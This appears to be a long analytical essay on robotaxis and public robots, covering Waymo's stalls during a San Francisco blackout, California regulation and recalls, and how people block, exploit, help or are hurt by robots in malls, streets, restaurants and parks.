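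The fleet's size matters in the same way. If the company had only 200 cars and the same staff, asking at 10% of dark signals would produce 5 requests a minute, and every car would get a quick answer. The precaution works for up to 400 cars. A growing company hires more staff, but it probably decides how many by looking at ordinary days. Suppose that on such a day, 20 of the 800 cars are driving among dark signals because of a local fault. They send one request every two minutes, so a team that can answer ten a minute seems larger than necessary. A city-wide blackout multiplies these requests by 40, to 20 a minute.

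The blackout was an external shift that required no new skill from the cars. Dark traffic signals went from rare to common for hundreds of cars at once, like the shared fault in the first section that disabled every station's robot on the same day. The police and firefighters who usually deal with stalled cars were also at their busiest.

The model simplifies the real event by starting its queue as soon as the lights fail. Waymo's requests did not surge until about 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals went dark. Nightfall or heavier traffic might explain the delay, but Waymo gives no reason for it.

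It also leaves out the cars' effect on each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis in pictures of the jams were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that a company with a poor system for ordering and assigning requests could suffer "spiraling delays", worse than the shortage of staff alone would cause. In the example, if one answer in five goes to a car that is blocked by another robotaxi and has to ask again, staff free only 8 cars a minute instead of 10. The number of stationary cars approaches 480, and the wait rises from 40 minutes to an hour. The same staff would do better if they dealt with the car at the front of each jam first, but to do that they need to see the fleet as a whole rather than as 800 separate cars.

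### Whether stopping in traffic counts as a safe state

Smith's main argument is about the minimal risk condition, the road-vehicle counterpart of a safe state. At level 3 of SAE's standard for automated driving, the system drives but a person has to be ready to take over. At level 4, which normally includes robotaxis, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition without relying on anyone.

According to Smith, whether Waymo's robotaxis are really level 4 depends on what a car does while it waits for remote assistance. If it continues safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label. For four years he has pushed for a "floor" in the standard, a minimum that a stop must meet before it counts as a minimal risk condition.

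Waymo's own statistics give him some support. By the standard of the Stanford commentary in the first section, a stop in the lane is a failure if the car itself could still have reached the shoulder. Over 96% of Waymo's stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so nearly all of these cars were mechanically able to move. What they lacked was an answer. (Whether a particular car could have got to the kerb depends on the traffic around it, which the figures don't show.)

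The label has practical consequences. If a car can always get out of the way by itself, a slow remote assistant only delays the passenger. If the car needs an answer from the assistant before it can clear a path for an ambulance, its safety depends partly on how many assistants are on duty, and regulators have as much reason to check staffing as to check the brakes.

For one car and a few minutes, stopping may well be the safest choice, because a stationary car rarely hurts anyone, while a car that misjudges a dark intersection could kill someone. Stopping might also have qualified as a minimal risk condition under the British definition from January 2020, which was based only on the likelihood of a collision. But the case for stopping weakens with each additional car and minute, because the danger shifts from people near the car to people elsewhere, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.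 A useful minimum standard would therefore have to cover where a car stops and for how long.

### Criticism, an apology and repairs

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems.

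The queue model supports his view that speed matters. If the company orders every moving car to park before it reaches another dark signal, staff need nine minutes to clear the 88 waiting cars when the order comes after ten minutes, and 31 minutes when it comes after an hour. In the actual blackout, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, and dispatchers had been calling for about two hours before the surge. But a company that suspends service at the first sign of trouble will sometimes strand people unnecessarily, on a day when they need taxis more. One man told Fortune that he had ordered an Uber to the airport because the blackout had closed his train station.

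Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted the government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman told the Cyprus Mail that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman added that after such a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

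Backup staff would be expensive. In the example, the company would need twice as many people as it has, and most of them would have little to do on any other day. Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context at dark signals so they send fewer requests. Staff also get an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

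Fewer requests would solve the queueing problem. If the hypothetical fleet sent requests at 1% of dark signals, it would need only a fifth of its staff's capacity. But the cars would then cross nine more signals in every hundred without checking with an assistant. Whether that is safe depends on how often the assistants used to tell cars to wait, which Waymo doesn't report in either of its two accounts.

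In its January filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the CPUC's new rules should address. It also opposed a required response time for passenger support, saying this would restrict a growing company's flexibility. Its tone had changed by March, when Sam Cooper of Waymo admitted at a hearing before the city's supervisors that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo apologised and said it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to prioritise urgent problems.

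But Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators the company had relative to its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity, SFCTA reported. Replacing the invented numbers in the queue model with real ones would require this information.

### California's rules for emergencies

The city had asked the CPUC to work on emergency planning with the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the state's other robotaxi regulator. The city wanted every company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, to test the plan in exercises with local agencies, and to disclose how many cars stop, where, and for how long.

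The DMV approved new rules on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out a law the state had passed before the blackout. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must respond to calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic *geofencing* request, which draws a virtual boundary around an area and requires the company to direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The rules took effect on 1 July. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* explains that police can now give companies a notice when their cars break traffic laws, and that a company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations.

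The 30-second limit directly addresses the 53-minute call. The geofencing rule might have helped less on 20 December. The city messaged companies twice, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car was still blocking the street at 5:43. A legal deadline gives a company a stronger reason to act, but a car waiting for an answer from staff can't leave the area until it gets one, so the deadline works only if the company has enough staff or its cars can get out of the way without them.

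### Crowds, floods and closed lanes

The first large test came on 4 July 2026, three days after the rules took effect, when crowds gathered in San Francisco for the fireworks. Waymo's cars appeared to stall in large numbers on a connecting road in the Presidio, a park in the north of the city. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter from Mayor Lurie to the state's transportation secretary, which said that by the end of the show robotaxis had become immobilised in travel lanes and brought traffic "to a standstill". Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including the Super Bowl and World Cup matches.

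The roads were already congested, and Uber, which also blamed Waymo in a letter to the city, is a competitor. The cause of the stalls is not clear either. But if Lurie's description is right, the winter repairs could not have helped much, because there was no blackout to mark on the map. Waymo had described its new alert as a response to requests about dead signals, and a crowd of pedestrians doesn't produce those. An alert triggered by the length of the request queue, whatever the requests were about, would be more likely to catch the next problem.

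Lurie asked the state for a framework requiring companies to "prove it before you deploy it". In August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The city also has a simpler precaution for big events, using geofences to keep robotaxis out, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of a *Fast Company* investigation.

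In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might not stop for a flooded lane. Soon afterwards, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo halted its service there and in several Texas cities, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported. It then tightened the weather restrictions on its cars.

On 18 November, a storm brought San Francisco its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. This time, Waymo had been watching the storm for hours and had reduced its fleet. It suspended its Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m., but at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One stopped in the lane with the least water and blocked traffic. Another stood in a flooded intersection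 for half an hour with a passenger inside before staff remotely moved it to the right-hand lane.

Some of these cars may have stopped because Waymo had made them more cautious about water. An update that makes cars less likely to enter flooded streets can easily make them refuse more passable ones, and vice versa. Waymo faces the same trade-off with its checks at dark signals.

Waymo has become quicker to take its cars off the road. It paused its San Francisco service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flood warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). On 23 November 2026, after several days of talks with the mayor, it paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived. It promised to resume gradually as the weather improved but gave no date (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*). World Journal's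 *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reported that forecasters had by then predicted less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, though they still expected coastal flooding. A pause keeps the streets clear but leaves passengers without a service they may depend on.

Waymo's freeway service is the best test of whether a repair lasts, because the same problem came back. Waymo began driving on California's freeways without human drivers in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Federal regulators attributed the failures to some cars not detecting closure signs and others giving priority to avoiding different hazards, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

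The cars returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. A recall filing reported eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November, three robotaxis drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

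On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The restriction stays in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections.

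Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo then filed two recalls on one day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November. The other followed a collision in May, in which a robotaxi stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand but moved again after something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this problem before it filed the recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are also asking whether an update from late 2025 stopped the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations they are investigating happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

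The repeated trouble with floods, closed lanes and school buses is a reason to wait for evidence from a real outage, or at least a realistic exercise, before relying on the dark-signal update. None of these events was a blackout, so the update may still work as Waymo intends. The fleet has grown by more than half since December 2025, so a future blackout could affect many more cars.

### Crash rates and traffic jams

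Waymo's crash record looks much better than this list of failures suggests. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that the number of crashes per million miles was falling. The total number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, as Waymo put more cars on the road. The newspaper also found that the vast majority of Waymo incidents caused no injuries.

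A robotaxi fleet can have a low crash rate and still block streets often. A car that stands in an intersection for 40 minutes drives no miles and will probably hit nobody. If it delays an ambulance and the patient dies, crash statistics will not include the death.

A yearly average also barely reflects what happens on rare days. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year, 40,000 of them during a blackout (both numbers are invented). Even if its cars crashed ten times as often as usual during the blackout, the crash rate for the year would rise by less than 0.5%. The average is the right number for someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi home on an ordinary evening, but a city planning for an earthquake needs to know how many cars might stop at once, where they would stop, and how quickly someone could move them.

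Hundreds of robotaxis stopped in traffic on the Saturday of the blackout, but this does not show that they injure more people than human drivers do. A city that banned robotaxis because of the blackout might have more crashes over the rest of the year.

Waymo stresses that the closed-lane events on freeways caused no collisions or injuries, but there were only eleven of them between 1 October and 9 November, too few to show that the risk was low. If each event carried the same independent risk of a collision, a risk of nearly one in four would still be statistically compatible with eleven events and no collisions. The DMV acted without waiting for a collision because there were construction workers in the closed-lane zones.

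## How people test, block and exploit robots in public places

A robot that moves among people has to stop when someone stands in front of it. In a shopping mall in Osaka, Japan, some children repeatedly blocked a robot's path in a hallway. They also insulted it and sometimes kicked and punched it. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) looked for a way for the robot to avoid this abuse.

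Researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused a mall robot. Most seemed to have done it because they were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed abusing it, and most regarded it as human-like. About half believed that it could perceive what they were doing, so telling children that the robot notices might not deter them.

Brščić and colleagues modelled the risk of abuse and built an escape planner, which temporarily moved the robot to a safer place, such as a busier part of the mall, when abuse looked likely. This reduced the number of cases, but Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that it also interrupted the robot's work. As an invented example, suppose children would block a robot for 30 minutes a day, and the planner instead sends it away 20 times a day for three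 minutes each time. The robot is safer but loses 60 minutes of work instead of 30. Running away also gives a reaction to any child who wants one.

Speaking to the children in strong, emotional or polite words did not seem to work well either, so Nishiwaki and colleagues tried anger. They asked ten members of their laboratory how they would react in the robot's place, and developed three styles from the answers. In the furious style, the robot swung its arm and spoke fast and loudly ("Get out of the way, now!"). In the quiet style, it looked down and spoke in a deeper voice, though still louder than normal. In the scolding style, it lectured in words deliberately a little too hard for a child.

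The robot's anger depended on a score from 0 to 100, which rose by 2 points for every second that someone blocked it and fell by half a point for every second that nobody did. Mild anger began at 65 and strong anger at 95. Starting from 0, the robot would become mildly angry after about 33 seconds of blocking and strongly angry after about 48. It would then need a minute without interference to fall back to 65.

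In a laboratory experiment with children, only the furious style reduced how often they blocked the robot. This effect might not last in a mall, because children who block a robot to see how it reacts may enjoy the furious reaction and do it again. A mall might also not want a robot that shouts at children.

### How blocking becomes a game

Children who notice that a robot always stops for safety can make a game of standing in front of it. This is a self-induced shift, because the robot's predictable behaviour changes how people act around it. The shift doesn't require any fault in the robot. Making the robot stop less reliably would spoil the game, but it would also make the robot less safe.

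In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada (2023) followed children from their first encounter with a robot to kicking and punching it, and built a model of how the abuse escalates. According to Nishiwaki and colleagues, Yamada found that abuse is very difficult to stop once many children take part, and recommended preventing the first act by a single child.

An invented example shows how much an audience can matter. Every day, five children start blocking a robot on their own initiative, and each child who blocks it inspires an average of 0.8 others to do the same. The first five inspire four more, those four inspire 3.2, and so on:

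5 / (1 − 0.8) = 25 children a day

The follow-up crimes in PredPol's formula add up in the same way. If the mall halves the number of children who start on their own, the total falls to 12.5. If it halves the copying instead, the total falls to 5 / (1 − 0.4) = 8.3. If each child inspired one or more others, the number would keep growing until the mall ran out of willing children or an adult stepped in. Preventing the first act helps, but moving the robot away from its audience may help more where copying is strong.

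### The crossing game

Adults have a better reason than children to exploit a machine that stops, because it can save them time. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) used game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars at crosswalks. The pedestrian can wait or cross at once and risk being hit, and the car can yield or keep going. This is a game of chicken, in which each side does best if the other gives way, but a collision is the worst result.

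In the model, the pedestrian gave way to a human driver but crossed in front of a self-driving car, which gave way. Millard-Ball explained in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that the pedestrian knows the self-driving car "will not be drunk or distracted" and will follow the law.

In a simplified version with invented values, crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian, being hit costs 10,000, and waiting is worth 0. If the car yields with probability q, the expected value of crossing is:

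q × 1 − (1 − q) × 10,000

This is above zero only if q is greater than 10,000 / 10,001, or about 0.9999.

| Chance that the car yields | Expected value of crossing |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | −9.0 |
| 99.99% | about 0 |
| 99.999% | 0.9 |
| 100% | 1 |

Even if a driver yields 999 times out of 1,000, the remaining risk is enough to keep a sensible pedestrian on the kerb. A self-driving car that always yields removes this deterrent.

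The effect depends on whether people can tell which cars drive themselves. Suppose 60% of cars drive themselves and always yield, while the other 40% have human drivers who yield 99.9% of the time. For a pedestrian who can't tell them apart, the chance that the next car won't yield is 0.04%, and crossing has an expected value of about −3. More than 90% of the cars would have to drive themselves before crossing had a positive expected value. But if people can easily recognise a robotaxi by its sensors, they can take advantage of even the first one in the city.

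However, nobody can learn a probability like 0.9999 from personal experience. Even after 1,000 crossings without a collision, a pedestrian could not rule out a risk of about 3 in 1,000 per crossing. They would need about 30,000 safe crossings to be reasonably confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. People are more likely to rely on a car's reputation, or to see it stop ten times and conclude that it always does. That conclusion is dangerous if the car yields 99.9% of the time, and it is also wrong for anyone who steps out too close for the car to stop in time.

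Millard-Ball writes in his abstract, quoted in *Dear Reader*, that pedestrians "will be able to behave with impunity". He sees some benefit in this, and likes autonomous vehicles to the extent that they make cities better places to walk and cycle. People gain from being able to cross a street without fear, but the passengers in the stopped car and everybody behind it have to wait.

Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, which is based on Millard-Ball's paper, describes two opposite ways cities could respond. They could remove crosswalks, put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws, or they could create more pedestrian streets and move drop-offs to the edges of business districts. In the example, a small average penalty is enough to deter jaywalking. A fine worth 50 with a 3% chance of being caught costs a pedestrian 1.5 on average, more than the gain of 1 from crossing early.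 Fines would also punish people who cross an empty street safely.

### What assertive driving can achieve

A company could also make its cars more assertive, for example by having them edge forward instead of waiting for every gap. This may help with a pedestrian who is still undecided on the kerb, because it shows that the car is going first. It helps much less with someone who knows the car will eventually stop.

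To deter that person through danger alone, the car would have to hit about one in 10,000 of the people who step out in front of it. If people did this 20,000 times a day in a city, the result would be two collisions a day. No company could accept that, so an assertive car must appear more dangerous than it is. People can learn this and step out anyway, just as children learn that a robot stops. The appearance of danger also becomes less convincing as the car gets better at avoiding collisions.

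The crossing game is a prediction, and Millard-Ball had not tried stepping in front of a self-driving car himself when his university interviewed him. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis of social media videos that shows a related problem in real traffic, where self-driving cars confused other drivers rather than being taken advantage of by them. The cars often stopped for no obvious reason, and other drivers couldn't tell whether they were yielding. Sometimes a self-driving car seemed to wait for another car but started to move just as the other did, and both got stuck.

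The traffic jam on 4 July 2026 doesn't settle the question either. According to Barmann, San Francisco's mayor wrote in his letter to the state that Waymo's cars "struggled to navigate growing volumes of vehicular traffic and pedestrians". A car that waits for every pedestrian would struggle in a crowd even if nobody wanted to exploit it.

### Attacks on robotaxis

Attackers can also take advantage of a car that won't drive into them. One night in May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo car in San Francisco while a passenger sat in the front seat. The car stood still for about ten minutes, and the windshield shattered in front of him. He couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger. Barmann, retelling the passenger's account from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, says police classified the attack only as "malicious mischief". Waymo refused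 to give the passenger its video, and police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

Stopping was not safe for this passenger. But a car that accelerates whenever people surround it could run over somebody crossing the road or a bystander trying to help. A human driver can usually tell an attacker from a pedestrian, and a remote assistant with a camera view might be able to as well, if one answers in time. During the San Francisco blackout, the main problem was the wait for remote assistants to answer.

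Some attacks on robotaxis may reflect repeated vandalism by a few people rather than widespread dislike of the cars. In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged one man with felony vandalism after four documented incidents in which he allegedly damaged Waymo cars. If a handful of people cause much of the damage, prosecuting them would reduce it more than redesigning the cars would. But a few cases can't show how common such attacks are, or whether they become more frequent as people learn how the cars respond.

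News of an attack or a malfunction may also change how much the public trusts such machines. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, built a mathematical model of this process for AI used in public decisions. Controversy changes people's trust, trust affects how much attention the next controversy gets, and past controversies make new ones more likely. Here is a simplified version for a single person, with invented numbers. T and C measure how far trust and controversy are above or below their usual levels:

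next T = 0.5 × T − 0.2 × C

next C = 0.1 × T + 0.8 × C

If a scandal raises controversy by 10, that increase shrinks to 8 and then 6.2, and trust eventually recovers. If the 0.8 in the second line is 1.1, because people remember controversies longer or because each one leads to more, the increase grows from 10 to 11 and then 11.9, while trust keeps falling. In the model, recovery depends on these links, not on how much people trusted the system at first.

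No field data support the model yet. Lai and colleagues say that its parameters must be estimated from data, and that the assumption that more trust leads to more controversy is a modelling choice. They also warn that a stable system can still be unfair.

### Users the designers did not expect

Most people who cause trouble for a robot aren't attacking it or trying to gain anything. For *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), Blair, Gregory and Foster put a talking robot head in a large church in the United Kingdom for three days. The robot asked departing visitors survey questions and answered questions about the church's history in six languages. One researcher walked around the church and noted unexpected behaviour.

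- Some visitors insisted on filming the conversation. Their phones covered their faces, which the robot's camera needed to see.
- Some took the separate microphone for a button. They tapped it or picked it up, which added noise and upset the software that worked out where speech was coming from.
- Children and adults touched the robot's face, and one person tried to roll its head, which could have damaged the motors.
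- Tourists leaned on the microphone's stand to photograph the church, or stepped into a closed-off area full of power cables.
- Some people stood in front of the robot to read the sign about the research. Others thought they were waiting to use it, and left.

An engineer could call several of these covariate shifts. For example, speech recognition that works well in a laboratory gets different sound when somebody holds the microphone. Changing the setup can be a better remedy than adding training data. Blair and colleagues suggest gluing the microphone down, labelling the equipment and showing people on a screen what the robot has understood.

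As a fallback, the designers had programmed the robot to end a conversation if a visitor repeatedly went off topic. In one incident, it did this to a group, and one visitor called it "a whore". The fallback worked as intended, but the visitors took it as a provocation or an invitation to go further. The notes come from one observer and don't count how often each behaviour occurred, so they are more useful as a list of things to test than as an estimate of risk.

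Staff can also object to a robot before the public gets to use it. Another research team had to earn the staff's trust before it could run its studies at a student services centre and at a drop-in service for refugees and asylum seekers. A technical test wouldn't reveal this problem, but a receptionist who doesn't want a robot can easily leave it switched off.

### The work of getting out of the way

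A robot can be a nuisance even if it never hits anyone. Brown and colleagues filmed two kinds of cleaning robots for six hours at a major European airport. The robots were technically competent but did not account for how people adjust to one another as they walk, who belongs to which group, or what different parts of the airport are for. When a robot suddenly stopped, people nearby could stop too, unsure whether to go or wait.

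Earlier studies that Brown and colleagues review found that bystanders often do unpaid work for machines described as autonomous. They clear a path or change direction, and in Tallinn they pushed delivery robots out of the snow. This work doesn't appear in a count of collisions. Suppose a cleaning robot makes 2,000 travellers a day lose three seconds each. That is 100 minutes of other people's time, which the airport doesn't pay for and probably doesn't measure. (For comparison, it might still be less than the time that travellers lose walking around a human cleaner's trolley.)

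If everybody steps aside for a robot, that could also distort its data, because its records would show that driving straight ahead works. Retraining the robot on those records could make it more likely to drive straight at people, and it would do worst with those who can't step aside quickly.

### Bystanders who help

Some people pay attention to a robot in difficulty without exploiting it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, built a robot that looked like a delivery robot and staged it getting stuck at a puddle full of leaves on a university campus in Sydney. When the robot was "uncertain", a pair of lenses flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw the robot's view of the puddle and a request for help. Two hidden researchers controlled the robot and its replies.

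In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times. Most told it that it was safe to go on, while some cleared the leaves or pushed the robot. Many enjoyed the encounter, and some felt sorry for the robot or wanted to help it learn. These people helped out of curiosity, which had also led children in Osaka to kick a robot.

But the great majority of passers-by did nothing. Based on average foot traffic at the three locations, about 13,200 people passed the robot during the trial, so there was one instance of help for about every 455 people. Someone helped the robot roughly every half hour, including time spent on interviews and on driving the robot back to its starting point. The busiest path had about four times as many passers-by per minute as the next busiest location, but slightly fewer instances of help per hour.

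Adding a waving flag and then a beep brought little improvement. Of 21 people who noticed the robot but walked on, nine hadn't realised it needed help. Another nine had realised but left it alone, mostly because they thought it was someone else's property or that they weren't qualified. Such restraint would be welcome in a mall with expensive robots, but it means robots can't rely on bystanders for help. A delivery company could perhaps accept a robot waiting half an hour at a puddle, but not in the middle of a road.

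A robot that takes advice from strangers may be given bad advice. In the trial, a hidden researcher decided when the robot should move again. A robot without an operator would need some way to check what passers-by tell it, in case one says "keep going" when there are steps ahead.

### Novelty and adaptation

People's behaviour around a robot changes over time for two reasons. They take an interest in the robot because it is new (*novelty*), and this interest fades. They also learn how the robot works (*adaptation*), and this knowledge tends to grow and spread to others. Researchers can easily mistake one effect for the other in a short trial.

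In this invented example, 20 people a day block a delivery robot out of curiosity in its first week, and this number halves every week. People also discover that the robot waits if they leave a bicycle in its path, which is a convenient place to park. The number of bicycles left there per day rises by two each week.

| Week | Blocked out of curiosity, per day | Blocked by bicycles, per day | Total |
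|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 14 | 14.2 |

A four-week trial would show the problem shrinking by more than half. The company might then buy more robots just as the bicycles became the main problem. Counting first-time and repeat encounters separately would help, as would recording why the robot had to stop.

How long a robot remains a novelty also depends on its location. Office workers who pass the same robot every day should get used to it within weeks. At an airport, most travellers are new each day, so the robot may remain a novelty for years.

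*RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12 days of data from a coffee robot that chatted with customers in a university building. The robot received 148 orders from 108 people, 15 of whom came back at least once. It answered a median of six customer remarks on first visits and 0.5 on return visits. On half of the return visits, it answered none.

Fading novelty could explain this drop, but the robot's behavior also changed. On some days it made small talk, and on others it kept to the order and ignored remarks that were not clearly meant for it. It made no small talk in the third week, when more customers would have been returning. Three people also made 22 of the 40 return visits, so the drop may reflect their habits as much as those of customers in general.

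The robot was supposed to remember regulars by the email address they typed in. It recognised them on only 16 of the 40 return visits, because people mistyped their address or used a different one. One regular entered a new string of nonsense every time, and the robot always greeted this person as a stranger. Pineda and colleagues had decided against storing facial features because of concerns about consent and data storage. Better recognition might therefore have reduced customers' privacy, which at least the regular who typed nonsense seems to have valued.

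In the clearest case of adaptation, a customer visiting with a group found the volume knob for the loudspeaker under the counter, and later came back and switched the speaker off shortly after ordering. The next day, the same customer told the robot to stop talking and turned the volume down while it was replying. Both times, the speaker stayed off for the customers who followed. The software kept recognising speech, composing answers and recording them as spoken, and the system did not detect that nobody could hear it.

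## Humanoid robots among customers and crowds

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Many of the humanoids the public meets are performers. In China, museums, parks and shopping centres have them dance or demonstrate martial arts, and one wedding company hired a small one as a flower child, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The magazine cites a forecast that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026.

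Three incidents became widely known in 2026 through short videos, and many viewers concluded that the robots had gone out of control. That phrase can cover at least four different causes, and more than one can apply to the same incident:

- *A learned model.* Software trained on data chose a wrong movement.
- *Operating conditions.* The robot moved as intended, but in a place where that movement was dangerous.
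- *Remote control.* An operator sent the wrong command, or the connection failed.
- *Hardware.* A motor, sensor or battery broke down.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

A robot dancing at a restaurant in Cupertino, California, run by the Chinese hot pot chain Haidilao, hit a table and sent chopsticks and condiments flying, but nobody was hurt. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*, dates the incident to a few weeks before 18 March 2026. Staff struggled to hold the robot while it danced for about another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. Video shows it waving its arms from side to side and kicking its legs as diners looked on, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Unstoppable' dancing robot causes chaos at California restaurant*.

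Haidilao said staff had moved the robot closer to the table at a guest's request, and the lack of space had affected its movements. It also told NBC News that all the movements were preprogrammed and the robot was "not malfunctioning or out of control" (eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*). An employee explained the incident slightly differently, saying somebody had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space" (*Mercury News*, cited in The Daily Beast's *restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos*).

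The two explanations are compatible. Both suggest that the robot was used outside its intended operating conditions, and a mistaken command may have been a second cause. The dance would have been harmless in an empty room. If the dance was preprogrammed, the movements that hit the table did not come from a learned model, although the robot may have used one to keep its balance. Haidilao has an interest in denying a malfunction, but the employee also mentioned the lack of space, and the video shows the robot dancing close to a table.

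Haidilao's statement that the robot was not malfunctioning is less reassuring than the company probably intended, because a robot that hits a table while working correctly has no fault to repair and will do so again whenever somebody puts it in the same place. A rule against moving the robot would help only as long as staff refused guests' requests to move it. The software could instead prevent the vigorous dance from starting unless a sensor detected enough free space.

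Staff also had trouble stopping the robot. In *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, Jacobs describes one employee holding it with one hand and using her phone with the other, apparently to find the controls in an app. Some viewers concluded that the robot had no emergency stop button. The video cannot confirm this, because staff might not have known where the button was, though the result was the same for the diners either way. In *The robot didn't go rogue*, Boran blames both the customer's request, which took the robot outside its safe operating limits, and the apparent lack of a reliable way to stop it.

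### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid in a wig performed martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. It punched and kicked while moving forward, then turned and kicked a boy of about six in the abdomen. He doubled over, and another boy pulled him away. The robot stopped and backed off, according to 星島頭條's *机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026). No barrier separated the robot from the children. A parent later said the boy was all right but staff had not reacted.

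The cause is less certain than in Cupertino. The parent said the park's manager was controlling the robot, according to HK01's *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地* (2026). Liberty Times' *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」* (2026) states this as fact. The park hung up when a newspaper called. It later posted videos of the robot wearing a sign that blamed its master, the legendary martial artist Zhang Sanfeng, and invited people who could take a beating to come to the show.

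Even if the manager held the remote control, the kick could have happened in several ways. He may have triggered it without noticing the boy, or started a routine that contained a kick. The robot kept moving forward, so it may also have drifted towards the children during the routine. The first two would be operator mistakes, but in the third he may have relied on the robot to stay in place. The lack of a barrier made all three more dangerous.

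The humanoid robot that kicked a small child at a public demonstration was "likely" a G1, a model made by the Chinese company Unitree, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, which also says that nobody has established the exact cause of the kick. The subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) says engineers think the robot worked "as intended", but the article quotes no engineer.

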